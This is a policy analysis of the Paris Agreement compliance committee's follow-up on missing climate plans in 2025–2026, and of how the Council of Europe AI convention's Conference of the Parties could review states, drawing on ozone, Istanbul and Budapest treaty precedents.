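Governments gave a wide range of reasons in their replies. Some lacked money, emissions data or people who could build the models. Others had trouble coordinating their ministries, had recently changed government, or were waiting for long domestic approval procedures to finish. A few cited political instability or armed conflict. Some also reported that the institutions meant to support them were slow or didn't respond.

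Four governments met the committee that autumn. They met online because the committee had no money to hold the meetings in person. Representatives of funding and training bodies joined when a government wanted them. All four governments gave dates for finishing their documents.

The table shows the position at the end of each meeting. The reports column counts countries that still owed at least one mandatory report.

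| Meeting ended | New plans filed | Plans missing | Reports missing | Parties that had never replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | 24 | 171 | 37 | letters not yet sent |
| 18 July 2025 | 32 | 163 | 33 | not stated |
| 2 October 2025 | 65 | 130 | 28 | over 45 |
| 27 March 2026 | 139 | 55 | 15 | 28 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 | 45 | 14 | 12 |

The committee received 75 new plans between October 2025 and March 2026, but the total rose by only 74. The United States, which had filed a plan, left the Agreement during that period, reducing the number of Parties from 195 to 194.

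According to PAICC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026), only one government had replied about its plan since October, and two about their reports, despite reminders. One government that had asked for a meeting never confirmed that it would come. In March the committee therefore decided to write individually to the 28 silent countries, asking each for an explanation, a meeting or both. Its members also discussed naming countries that still hadn't replied by July, but they disagreed and postponed the decision.

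In a message to all the Parties on 1 June, the head of the UN climate secretariat, Simon Stiell, pointed out that 55 plans had still been missing in March, more than a year after the deadline (UNFCCC, *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement*, 2026).

The UNFCCC report on the July meeting confirms the two figures reported in the press, 45 missing plans and 12 countries that had answered none of the committee's notifications. Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) described all 12 as countries that had not explained a missing climate plan, but according to the committee, each owed a plan, a report or both.

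The committee invited the twelve countries to a consultation at its next meeting, on 1–4 September 2026. It also decided to write to governments that had missed the dates they promised. Fifteen months after the first cases opened, some members volunteered to study the five measures in the rules and report back. Meanwhile, the secretariat was finishing a guide to the help available for preparing plans and reports.

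PAICC's *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) scheduled the twelve countries, the work on measures and a draft of the 2026 annual report for discussion in September. The members had agreed to decide then whether to name the twelve in the report, depending on how the countries responded. It is unclear how many of the twelve attended or what the members decided about naming them.

By 18 November 2026, the number of Parties that had filed a new plan had risen to 167, leaving about 27 without one. The figure of 167 comes from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft of the main political statement of that month's climate conference in Antalya. The governments there never adopted the statement.

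### How much of this was the committee's doing?

*Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026), by the US climate think tank C2ES, credits the committee with having "increased compliance significantly". It counts 106 plans that the committee helped along. The committee's reports show that 126 of the 171 countries had filed by July 2026, so the record looks even better on a simple before-and-after count.

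But a before-and-after count overstates the committee's effect by including plans that governments would have filed anyway. The biggest batch, the 75 plans, arrived in the months around the November 2025 climate conference in Belém, where a government without a plan could expect awkward questions. E3G noted that in early October the EU, China, India and most other members of the G20 had yet to file. These governments have plenty of staff and were mostly waiting on their own political decisions, so a letter from Bonn probably made little difference to them.

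The silent countries are a better test, because they had already failed to respond to most of the ordinary pressure. Between October and March, general reminders produced one reply about a missing plan. Between March and July, after the individual letters, 16 governments replied about their plans and three about their reports, and the silent group shrank from 28 to 12. The letters seem to have had a real effect, but they coincided with the discussion about naming countries and with Stiell's message, and any of the three could have prompted a given reply. A reply is also much easier to produce than a plan, and only ten new plans came in over the same period.

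The meetings with individual governments have had modest results so far. Of the four countries that met the committee in autumn 2025, one had filed its plan by March 2026, and the committee was still following up with the other three in July. Some of the four had said they weren't getting enough support. The committee can introduce a government to a fund, but it has no money to give and no say over what the fund does. The ozone committee had much more leverage over Russia, because Russia's grant depended on its answers to the committee.

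The Paris committee is short of money even for its own work. It schedules its meetings "subject to the availability of financial resources", and the secretariat legal team it relies on has needed voluntary contributions from the EU, Japan, Switzerland and, earlier, Norway.

### The argument over restraint

Punishment would not remove many of the reasons governments gave, such as missing data or armed conflict. Harsher treatment might also drive countries out, as it arguably did with Canada under the Kyoto Protocol. The United States left the Paris Agreement even though no one could penalize it under the agreement, and C2ES's *COP30 Mitigation Ambition Reflections* (2026) lists that withdrawal among the reasons governments find it harder to agree at climate conferences.

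A committee that judged whether targets were ambitious enough would also need a standard, and governments haven't agreed on one. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, says that governments in Antalya could not even agree on guidance about the features a national plan should have. If the committee's twelve experts set their own standard, they would probably lose their mandate before long.

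The campaign network Demand Climate Justice attacked the whole approach in a statement, arguing that letting governments set their own targets allows rich, polluting countries to ignore science and fairness. This criticism has a lot of merit. According to *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026), the world would still warm by around 2.6°C if every country carried out its current pledges, compared with well over 4°C without UN climate cooperation. The Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C. The committee could close all its cases without lowering the 2.6°C figure, because even a weak plan is enough to close a case.

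This is an objection to what governments agreed in 2015, which the committee can't change. Stiell, quoted in Changemakr Asia (2025), considers the Agreement "clearly working" but says it lacks enforceability, and he thinks each country should enforce it at home.

The committee's secrecy is easier to criticize. It discusses individual countries in private, and its reports give the number of countries involved without naming them. Yet the registry of plans is public, so anyone can work out which countries haven't filed. Journalists identified Azerbaijan this way in 2025, a year after it hosted the climate conference, and in 2026 they noted that Oman had filed after the July meeting. If the committee published its list of twelve, it would add only which governments had ignored its letters.

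Lack of capacity is a weak reason for leniency here. Preparing a national climate plan takes money and expertise, but answering a letter takes very little of either, and the twelve countries had had more than a year. Biosafety officials under the Cartagena Protocol published the names of six unresponsive countries in June 2026 while still offering to help them, so a committee can name countries without becoming punitive. The Paris committee may still be unable to do the same, because its members are divided and any vote requires a three-quarters majority.

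The Parties have asked the committee to review its own rules and make recommendations for their meeting in November 2027. Before then it will have new cases, because the second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026. The next climate plans are due on 11 February 2030. The committee announced that exact date four years ahead, after some of its members complained that governments needed a clearer deadline than they got in 2025.

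## What follow-up does the Council of Europe's AI convention provide for?

The AI convention has not taken effect, so its follow-up mechanism is not yet operating. The treaty has no Conference of the Parties, no government has to report under it, and nobody has decided what a report should look like. For now, a steering committee promotes ratification, and the Council of Europe trains officials in a method for assessing the risks of AI systems.

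### Four ratifications short

The convention had 21 signatures and one ratification in September 2026, two years after it opened for signature, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union had ratified it on 15 May, during a meeting of ministers in Moldova. No further ratification appeared on the Council of Europe's AI news page, which had items up to 24 November.

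To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is a separate organisation and not one of the Council's 46 members.

The EU's way of joining also left fewer countries that could supply those three. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but none is ratifying the convention. The Council of the European Union reasoned in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that the convention covers much the same ground as existing EU law, above all the AI Act, so only the EU has the power to conclude it. That leaves 19 other Council of Europe members. Fifteen of them have signed, including San Marino and the United Kingdom, while Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council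 of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

The EU governments arranged for the European Commission to propose that the member states join the convention as well if the EU doesn't get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties. But the Conference will settle its voting rules only after the convention takes effect, so this fallback can't help bring it into force.

Nine states signed the convention on the first day in September 2024, and none of those nine has ratified it. Among the signatories, Moldova, Canada and Israel told a meeting in April 2026 that they were trying to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2026). The programme of an anniversary conference in Zurich that September included Switzerland's path to ratification. If all four ratified, the total would reach five, but the convention would still need ratification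 by one more Council member.

The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. Even if the missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027. The Conference would then have until 1 April 2028 to adopt its rules of procedure, and the first reports would be due by 1 April 2029. The Council of Europe already calls the EU the convention's first Party, but the EU's two-year reporting period can hardly start before there is a Conference to report to.

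### The Conference of the Parties

Most of the follow-up mechanism is a single body. Under Article 23 of the treaty text that the Council of Europe published, every Party sends representatives to the Conference, which has six tasks:

- help the Parties apply the convention, which includes identifying problems and looking at the effects of any reservation or declaration that a Party has made;
- consider additions and amendments to the convention;
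- make specific recommendations on how to interpret and apply it;
- exchange information on legal, policy and technological developments;
- help Parties settle disputes amicably;
- work with outside groups, if appropriate through public hearings.

The first and third tasks come closest to monitoring. The first involves little work on reservations, because the convention permits only one, which lets a federal state limit its obligations where its provinces or states hold the relevant powers. Declarations are likely to give the Conference more to discuss, since every Party must make one about how it will deal with private companies.

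On the third task, the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty describes a "general advisory role". The Conference might, for example, suggest what a legal term in the convention means. Its recommendations are not binding, but the drafters expected the Parties to take them into account in good faith because the recommendations express the joint opinion of all the Parties.

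Article 23 has no list of stronger measures like the Montreal Protocol's, which ends with suspending a country's rights. The closest equivalent is a power to restrict the participation of a Party that has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the Council's statute. This power would not apply to a government merely because it ignored the AI convention.

The treaty sets no meeting schedule for the Conference, whereas the ozone committee normally meets twice a year. Under Article 23(3), the Council of Europe's Secretary General calls a meeting "whenever necessary", and must call one if the Committee of Ministers or more than half of the Parties request it. The Committee of Ministers is the Council's decision-making body and includes all 46 member governments, even those that have not joined the AI convention.

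Paragraph 131 of the explanatory report is narrower than Article 23. It repeats that the Secretary General convenes the Conference as appropriate, but adds that "it can only be convened at the request of" a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers. If three of the first five reports did not arrive, the Secretary General could call a meeting about the missing reports under Article 23 without asking anyone. Under paragraph 131, the Secretary General would have to wait for a request, and the three governments that owed the reports could block a majority of the five Parties.

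The article should prevail over the explanatory report, which states on its first page that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. A government that preferred not to meet could still cite the report's paragraph, but the Conference could remove the doubt by setting a meeting schedule in its rules.

Those rules are important because the treaty leaves the format of the reports and the process for handling them to the Conference. The Parties must adopt the rules by consensus within twelve months of the convention taking effect. The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines consensus as a decision without a formal vote and without sustained objection, so a single government that keeps objecting can hold up the rules. This leaves little room for the "consensus minus one" that the ozone treaty's Parties used against Russia. Governments that want a serious procedure can point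 to paragraph 133 of the explanatory report, under which the rules must ensure effective follow-up.

Funding should be less of a problem for the Conference than it is for the Paris Agreement's committee. The Council of Europe's ordinary budget covers its members' share of the Conference's costs, and Parties from outside the Council must pay a contribution agreed with the Committee of Ministers. The Council's secretariat will assist the Parties, but unlike the ozone secretariat, it has no role of its own under Article 23 in raising a Party's failure to report. The Conference might add one in its rules.

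### What a Party has to report

Article 24 requires each Party to file a first report within two years of joining and then to report "periodically", at an interval the treaty does not fix. The report must describe what the Party has done to carry out Article 3(1)(a), which concerns the public sector, and Article 3(1)(b), which concerns private companies.

Under (a), a Party must apply the convention to AI that public authorities use, or that private firms use on their behalf. The drafters understood "public authority" broadly, from supranational bodies down to municipalities. Public procurement also falls under (a), as does a company that runs a city's benefits software under contract. Applying the convention includes having "adequate" requirements for transparency and oversight, making sure someone is accountable for harm to human rights, and protecting elections and courts from misuse of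 AI.

The duty under (b) is looser. A Party must "address" the risks and impacts of AI in the rest of the private sector in a way that fits the convention's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

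Three of the 21 signatories had made such a declaration by late October 2026, according to the Treaty Database. The EU and Norway chose to apply Chapters II to VI, the EU through its AI Act and Norway without naming a law. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not name any. Other governments can therefore see which route Norway and Ukraine chose, but learn very little about what companies will have to do. The remaining signatories can still make their declarations when they ratify.

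The second option can be quite undemanding. According to the explanatory report, a Party has to do more than acknowledge the risks, but it may rely on administrative or voluntary measures instead of new legislation. On that reading, a government could list its companies' participation in the Hiroshima code or the Seoul commitments among its measures. The only binding instrument of the three would then depend partly on the two voluntary ones. The drafters did expect governments that choose this option to develop their approach over time, and successive reports could show whether they had.

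A first report can meet the requirement without listing any new measures. Many of the convention's articles oblige Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, a phrase the drafters chose so that governments could rely on existing laws, including general laws on data protection or discrimination that don't mention AI. This makes sense for countries with strong existing protections, but when a report lists no new measures, a reader can't tell whether the government reviewed its laws and found them sufficient or never reviewed them.

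The reports also cover activities, and Article 24 does not require countries to report results. A government can describe its laws, guidelines and training courses without disclosing how often public bodies' AI systems have harmed anyone. There is no numerical limit for discrimination by a welfare algorithm, as there is for ozone-depleting chemicals, so someone would have to judge whether a country's oversight was adequate. That requires information from outside the report, for instance from national regulators, courts or campaign groups. The Conference may hear such groups at public hearings but is not required to.

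Since only the EU is joining, it will presumably file one report for 27 countries. A problem with policing software in one of them might not be reported to the Conference, and if it were, it would be as part of an account of how EU law works. Governments outside the EU will each have to report for themselves, so the Conference may get more detail about countries such as San Marino than about EU members such as Germany.

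### What the reports can leave out

Some of the most sensitive uses of AI fall outside the convention, and so outside the reports.

A Party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the exception covers an activity only to the extent that it relates to national security. If an agency also uses a national security system for another purpose, the convention applies to that other use. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. The convention does not say who decides whether an activity relates to national security, and in practice the government concerned will probably decide first.

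Other Parties may find it hard to discuss AI for national security with the EU. In their 2026 decision, the EU governments told the Commission not to take any position on the subject, or even discuss it, when representing the EU at the Conference. National security remains the responsibility of each EU country, and those countries will not be Parties. Each may send one representative to the Conference, but only as part of the EU delegation.

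The convention excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

The convention also excludes most research and development. It does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A trial of a new surveillance system on people in a railway station would probably be covered, while training a large model in a data centre usually would not. Once a developer makes a system available, its design and development should in principle meet the convention's requirements too, so the exemption only delays scrutiny.

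The delay matters most for the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, because their promise not to develop a model that exceeds their risk thresholds applies before release. The convention's main provision for that stage is Article 25, under which governments share information, "as appropriate", about risks that arise in research.

### National oversight bodies and disputes

The convention leaves detailed checking to national authorities. Under Article 26, each Party must set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance with the convention. The body must work independently and impartially, and the government must give it the powers, expertise and resources it needs.

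Governments have wide freedom in choosing an oversight body. They can extend the role of an existing data protection authority, equality body or human rights institution, or create a new body. The Council of Europe's explanatory report requires "functional" independence, meaning sufficient distance from the ministers and legislators involved, but accepts that an oversight function may sit inside a government body. A unit in a digital ministry could therefore qualify, even if the ministry also promotes AI in public services, as long as the unit can work without interference.

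A capable national body could achieve more than the Conference. It can have legal powers to demand documents, and it is close enough to learn about a faulty system from the people affected. The environmental committees mostly have to work from what governments send them. However, the convention does not require national bodies to send their findings to the Conference, and Article 24 makes the Party responsible for the report. If a national body concluded that its government had broken the convention, the government could leave that finding out of its report. Other governments would then have to learn of it from the press or from the body's publications.

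Suppose one Party believes another's police are using facial recognition in a way that violates the convention. Article 29 requires the two governments to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, which can include going to the Conference. According to the explanatory report, they can go to the Conference only if both consent, and its role is then consultative and non-binding. Both must also agree to any other procedure, such as arbitration, so the accused government can reject every forum the other proposes, though it must still seek a settlement.

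The AI convention has no procedure like the Montreal Protocol's, under which a complaint reaches the committee even if the accused government never agrees or answers. Article 29 covers disputes between Parties, so members of the public cannot use it. The people most likely to object to a government's use of facial recognition are usually its own residents, and they have to go to the national oversight body or a domestic court.

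### CDNET, the caretaker committee

Until the Conference exists, the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) looks after the convention. CDNET started work on 1 January 2026, taking over from the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which had drafted the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) make CDNET the convention's "custodian" and instruct it to "follow and promote its signatures and ratifications". Its job is therefore to get governments to join, and it has no mandate to examine how they treat AI afterwards.

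All 46 member governments have a seat and a vote on CDNET, the committee responsible for the convention. The EU is the only organisation that has ratified the convention, but it may only attend, while each of the 27 countries that are not ratifying can vote. CDNET holds two three-day plenary meetings a year, and its terms of reference run until the end of 2027. If the convention still lacks the ratifications it needs by then, the Committee of Ministers will have to renew those terms or make another body responsible.

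CDNET first met in Strasbourg on 15–17 April 2026. A senior Council official urged everyone to work towards ratification, and delegations then exchanged news. North Macedonia announced a signing ceremony, which took place in May, and the EU expected to ratify within weeks and did so. The committee also heard that nearly a hundred activities had been held since its predecessor's last meeting to raise awareness of the convention and promote signature and ratification. Armenia and Bosnia and Herzegovina signed during that period, but nobody ratified. Governments can delay for many reasons, including slow parliaments, and the committee's terms of reference give it no power to ask a signatory to explain a delay.

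The April meeting also showed how a unanimity requirement can delay a minor decision. CDNET admitted 34 organisations as observers, but Türkiye objected to one more, a network that campaigns against online hate. The committee accepted the objection, then reopened the question the next day at the request of the Netherlands. It could not agree unanimously on whether to refer the matter to a higher body, and postponed the decision until June, according to the Council of Europe's record of the meeting.

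The Council of Europe reported that CDNET turned to practical guidance at its second plenary, on 21–23 October 2026, and adopted two more parts of its risk-assessment method. About 170 people took part, in Strasbourg and online. The next plenary is due on 6–8 April 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET*.

### HUDERIA

The method, which nobody is legally obliged to use, is called HUDERIA, short for Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment. It is meant to help users identify where an AI system could endanger any of the three, assess how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduce it. This follows the convention's approach, in which governments scale their measures to the probability and severity of harm. The chair of the former committee explains in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* that users combine technical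 questions about a system with questions about the setting in which people will use it.

The former committee adopted the general methodology in 2024. In November 2025 it added working materials for the first stage, Context-Based Risk Analysis (COBRA). The two parts that CDNET adopted in October 2026 cover consulting the people a system may affect and who is responsible for what during an AI project. CDNET is due to finish public procurement guidelines and templates for the paperwork by the end of 2027. The procurement guidelines could be the most useful of these, since a public body that is about to buy a system can still demand information from the supplier or decide not to buy.

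The Council has also been teaching people to use the method. Around 90 people from justice ministries, data protection authorities, parliaments and security services attended a training academy in Strasbourg in June 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025). That September, participants at a workshop in Bucharest worked through a cybercrime case, looking for risks in how a system's developers had collected data and how the model behaved. Thirty people attended an academy on health, run with the OECD, in Paris in September 2026, and local authorities from 18 countries attended another academy in November.

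These figures show interest, but not whether any participant later assessed a real system. Ukraine's digital ministry has gone further by trying out HUDERIA in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which AI and blockchain start-ups work on their products with experts from the relevant ministries. Ukrainian officials told the committee that the sandbox shows regulators what problems companies run into, which helps the government write policy.

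HUDERIA is the only part of the convention's support that governments can use today, and they can use it without signing or ratifying the convention. Romania, an EU country that will not join separately, hosted a workshop. South Korea and Egypt, which have not signed, have spoken of aligning their national approaches with models such as HUDERIA. This openness helps the method spread, but it also means that access to help gives governments no reason to ratify. Russia, by contrast, had to answer the ozone committee's questions to keep its grants.

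CDNET is supposed to open an online platform with the OECD by the end of June 2027 to collect examples of HUDERIA in use. CDNET's terms of reference give "successful use cases" in the public sector as an example of the platform's intended content. Officials could learn a lot from those, but an agency whose assessment went badly, or that never did one, would have little reason to contribute.

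## Could the AI convention's Conference of the Parties review states one by one?

The Parties could set up a review of individual states without amending the AI convention. They would probably have to write it into the Conference's rules of procedure, which they must adopt by consensus, so any government that doesn't want to be reviewed can delay it.

The convention creates no compliance committee and, unlike Article 8 of the Montreal Protocol, doesn't tell the Parties to create one. Other treaty bodies have set up committees without such an instruction. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on projects that may damage a neighbouring country's environment, originally had no such instruction, and its Parties set up an implementation committee by an ordinary decision in 2001.

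### What the text leaves open

The AI convention's rules of procedure cover more than the usual questions of who chairs a meeting, who may speak and how people vote. Under paragraph 133 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report, they also establish how the whole follow-up system operates and must make it effective.

The Conference also controls the format of the national reports and the process for handling them. "Process" could cover a standard questionnaire, reminders for late reports, written questions from other governments and a session at which the reporting state answers them. Two Parties could read each report in advance and draft conclusions for the others to discuss.

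Those conclusions could take the form of the "specific recommendations" that the treaty text published by the Council of Europe allows. The text doesn't settle whether a recommendation may single out one state, though the word "specific" suggests that it may. The explanatory report allows recommendations on "any question" of application, but its only example, the meaning of a legal term, concerns all parties.

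The rules could also provide for a public hearing on each report. A campaign group or a national oversight body could then describe, for example, a faulty benefits system that the government had left out of its report.

Outside experts are harder to arrange, because Article 23(6) only lets the Conference propose to the Committee of Ministers ways of using them. The explanatory report describes this paragraph a little more broadly, as pointing to the possibility of seeking expert advice. The Conference could probably invite a specialist to a meeting on its own authority, but a permanent panel with staff and travel money would need the ministers' support.

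The explanatory report also "strongly" encourages the Parties to invite governments that have signed but not ratified the convention to share what they are doing about AI risks. A small Conference could use these invitations to try out its questionnaire on more countries.

### GREVIO: experts with a mandate in the treaty

The Council of Europe already reviews countries one by one under several treaties. The Istanbul Convention of 2011, on violence against women, has one of the stronger systems. Its monitoring body, GREVIO, has 10 to 15 independent experts. The Parties nominate and elect the members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives.

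Articles 66 to 68 of the treaty set out most of the procedure. GREVIO sends a country a questionnaire, studies its report and discusses it with officials. It may take information from campaign groups and human rights institutions, and it can visit the country if it needs to know more. The government may comment on a draft, but GREVIO adopts the final report itself and publishes it with the government's comments. A separate committee of the Parties can then make recommendations to the country and set a date for it to report back.

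Finland shows how reviewing states one by one can contribute to legal change. When GREVIO published its report on Finland in September 2019, Finnish law defined rape mainly by violence, threats or the victim's inability to resist, while the Istanbul Convention focuses on the absence of consent. GREVIO urged Finland to change the definition, and a consent-based law took effect on 1 January 2023.

GREVIO's report was not the only cause of the change. Finnish campaigners had been demanding it before the report appeared, and the government that took office in June 2019 had already promised it. The report added a public statement from outside the country that the existing law did not meet the requirements of a treaty Finland had ratified. The Paris Agreement's committee can't make that kind of statement about a country's climate plan.

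The Conference couldn't copy GREVIO through its rules alone. It could ask for experts, but the AI convention gives nobody the right to visit a country or to publish a finding without the Parties' approval. Adding these powers to the treaty would require an amendment, which needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers and acceptance by every Party. An additional protocol would be easier because it could bind only the states that joined it, but the states most in need of review could stay out.

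### The Cybercrime Convention Committee: assessment by the Parties

The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is a closer precedent. Under Article 46, the Parties are to "consult periodically" about how to use and implement the treaty, about legal and technological developments, and about possible amendments. The article creates no expert group or duty to report, and it doesn't mention assessing anyone.

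The Parties began meeting as the Cybercrime Convention Committee in 2006. In late 2011 they decided to assess how each Party was applying the convention, starting with the narrow topic of data preservation. Computer records can vanish within days, so the convention requires every Party to have a quick way of ordering someone to keep data while investigators apply for access to it. The committee sent all the Parties a questionnaire, compared their answers with the relevant articles and adopted a report in December 2012 with conclusions on each country. Many Parties had no specific preservation power and relied on ordinary search or production orders. The committee recommended that they legislate, and later checked what they had done.

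Its next round of reviews covered how governments help each other obtain electronic evidence. The 2014 report found that answering a request commonly took six to 24 months. That finding informed negotiations on a new protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, so the reviews helped change international rules as well as national laws.

Article 23 of the AI convention uses the same "consult periodically" formula as Article 46 of the Cybercrime Convention, but adds much that Article 46 lacks, including specific recommendations and public hearings. Article 24 also requires parties to report. A government that called individual assessment unlawful under the AI convention would have to explain why the Cybercrime Convention Committee could assess states individually under a treaty with fewer such provisions.

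The political conditions for reviewing states one by one are less favourable under the AI convention than under the Budapest Convention. A prosecutor in one country often needs data held in another, so each Party to the Budapest Convention has a selfish reason to want the others' laws to work. Governments have much less to gain from fair welfare algorithms abroad. It is also fairly easy to check whether a country has the preservation order the Budapest Convention requires, but much harder to say whether its transparency requirements under the AI convention are "adequate".

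Some duties in the AI convention are nearly as concrete, though, and the Conference could begin with those. Each Party must have a national oversight body, give people whose human rights an AI system has violated an effective way to complain to the authorities, and assess whether it needs to ban or suspend any uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. A first round could ask every Party which body is responsible for oversight, how many complaints it received and whether anyone carried out the assessment. These questions would be hard to answer with a general description of national law.

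### How the follow-up chapter grew

The drafting history doesn't rule out a state-by-state review by the Conference of the Parties. The preparatory committee that worked on the treaty until 2021 had a sub-group on cooperation, compliance and follow-up. According to *Progress Report* (Valcke and Villa, 2021), the sub-group started later than most of the others. By June 2021 the committee's legal working group had not examined its results in detail. The committee's final paper, published by the Council of Europe and dated December 2021, had two sentences on the subject and recommended a "committee of the parties" based on the standard provisions of other Council of Europe treaties.

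The table shows what happened to the idea in the published drafts. Negotiators put square brackets around text they had not settled.

| Text | Body | Adoption of its rules | Power to comment on interpretation and application | Public hearings | Reports from Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Consultation of the Parties | no method given | opinions | no | no |
| January 2023 | Consultation of the Parties | no method given | opinions | no | no |
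| July 2023 | Conference of the Parties | by consensus, in brackets | may consider matters | no | no |
| December 2023 | Conference of the Parties | by consensus | specific recommendations, in brackets | yes | no |
| Final text, May 2024 | Conference of the Parties | by consensus, within 12 months | specific recommendations | yes | yes |

The earliest draft of the convention, a restricted document by the Council of Europe (2022) that the civil liberties group Statewatch published, included an appendix with a common method for assessing the risks of AI systems. Each Party would have had to base its own method on this model, which the Parties could have revised by unanimous agreement. Reviewers would then have had a shared standard for comparing national practice. The revised draft of January 2023 (Council of Europe, 2023) no longer included the power to revise a common method. The idea of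 a common method survives in HUDERIA, which governments are not required to use.

The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) gave the body its present name but removed its power to express opinions. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from December of that year, restored a version of that power in the form of recommendations and added hearings and outside expertise.

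The duty to report was added in the last three months of negotiation. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, it was absent in December 2023, and negotiators finished the text in March 2024. A review of individual states would depend most on this duty, and its late addition may be why Article 24 leaves so many details to the Conference.

None of these drafts provided for reviewing states one by one, so opponents of such review can't point to a clause that the negotiators deleted. Supporters can't show from the drafts that anyone intended it, but they can say that the follow-up chapter became stronger during the negotiations.

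### The critics and the negotiators

Civil society groups had little say in this. In January 2023, four of them, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) and AlgorithmWatch, protested that the Council of Europe had shut them out of the drafting group. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reproduces their statement, in which they say they had contributed to the Council's work on AI for more than two years. According to the explanatory report, however, 68 civil society and industry representatives took part in the negotiations as observers. Both accounts can be true, because observers can attend plenary meetings while governments settle the wording in a smaller group.

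Most of the criticism concerned what the treaty covers. In September 2023, civil society groups urged governments to leave out references to national security, or at least to allow only restrictions that were set out in law, necessary and proportionate. In March 2024, the EU's data protection supervisor criticised the treaty's scope and its lack of clarity and clear prohibitions.

The Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of the Council of Europe's national parliaments, gave its opinion in April 2024. According to Digital Watch, it welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover private companies to the same extent as public bodies. It also thought the text could have made clearer that governments must tell citizens when they use AI in procedures that lead to binding legal decisions. The treaty that the Committee of Ministers adopted a month later still gave governments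 a choice over how to cover private companies, so the Assembly could only hope that they would choose the stricter option when they ratified it.

The follow-up chapter attracted much less attention, although these complaints are relevant to it. A reviewer can't ask about national security systems that fall outside the convention, and a reviewer has less to ask about companies if a government has chosen "other appropriate measures".

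The negotiators' stated reasons for the design were equality and flexibility. According to the Council of Europe, a body of all the Parties ensures that each takes part equally in decisions and follow-up, and the absence of a fixed meeting schedule reflects the mechanism's flexibility. These reasons have some merit. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including Canada, Japan and the United States, helped draft the treaty, and a procedure run by the Council's own members might have put them off. However, equal participation is compatible with individual review, as shown by the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which assesses European and non-European Parties with the same questionnaire.

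### One consensus, then perhaps votes

The treaty doesn't say how the Conference must take decisions once it has adopted its rules. The Parties could therefore agree by consensus to adopt later decisions by majority, including conclusions about a particular state, so that no state could veto criticism of itself. They could also borrow the ozone treaty's rule that a government may not help adopt a recommendation about itself.

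The best time to introduce state-by-state review is probably at the start. The first Conference may have as few as five Parties, and governments that ratify early are likely to be among the keener ones. States that join later would have to accept the existing rules or persuade the other Parties to change them.

A small Conference has disadvantages too. If five governments review each other, each will be judged by the four it has just judged, which encourages politeness. The treaty also has no provision for what happens if the Parties fail to agree on rules within twelve months. Their first reports would still be due, but there would be no agreed format or procedure for handling them.

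### The EU's 27 votes

The most likely cause of such a delay is the EU's plan to seek 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member state, even though it intends to join without them. The Council of the European Union announced this plan in its decision of April 2026.

In the smallest possible Conference, with the EU and four other Parties, the EU would have 27 of 31 votes, enough to pass or block any decision that required a simple, two-thirds or three-quarters majority. If all 21 signatories ratified, it would have 27 of 47 votes, which is still a majority but five votes short of two thirds. If the EU had only one vote, it would have the same voting weight as San Marino.

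The EU can defend its figure of 27 votes on the grounds that its member states hold 27 of the 46 seats in the Council of Europe, and each would have had its own vote if it had joined the convention separately. But the usual treaty formula doesn't support 27 votes for an organisation that joins alone. Under the Paris Agreement, the EU has as many votes as it has member states that are Parties. The Council of Europe's secretariat proposed the same formula for the AI convention, and it appears in brackets in the December 2023 draft. Since no EU country is joining, that clause, read literally, would have given the EU no votes. The final text omits the clause and has no voting rule in its place.

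The rules need consensus, so the EU can't get its 27 votes by outvoting other Parties. Any other Party can block the demand, and the EU can block rules that give it fewer votes. The EU will also negotiate slowly, because its governments must adopt its position on the rules in a formal decision, on a proposal from the Commission, and they want a say in every other position the Commission takes in the Conference.

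The worst outcome for individual review would be if the EU had 27 votes and no rule required a Party to abstain on its own case. The EU could then reject any conclusion about itself for as long as it had a majority. It has shown under the Aarhus Convention that it is willing to resist a finding against it. The other Parties could offer the EU its 27 votes in return for an abstention rule, or could require decisions to have the support of most Parties as well as most votes.

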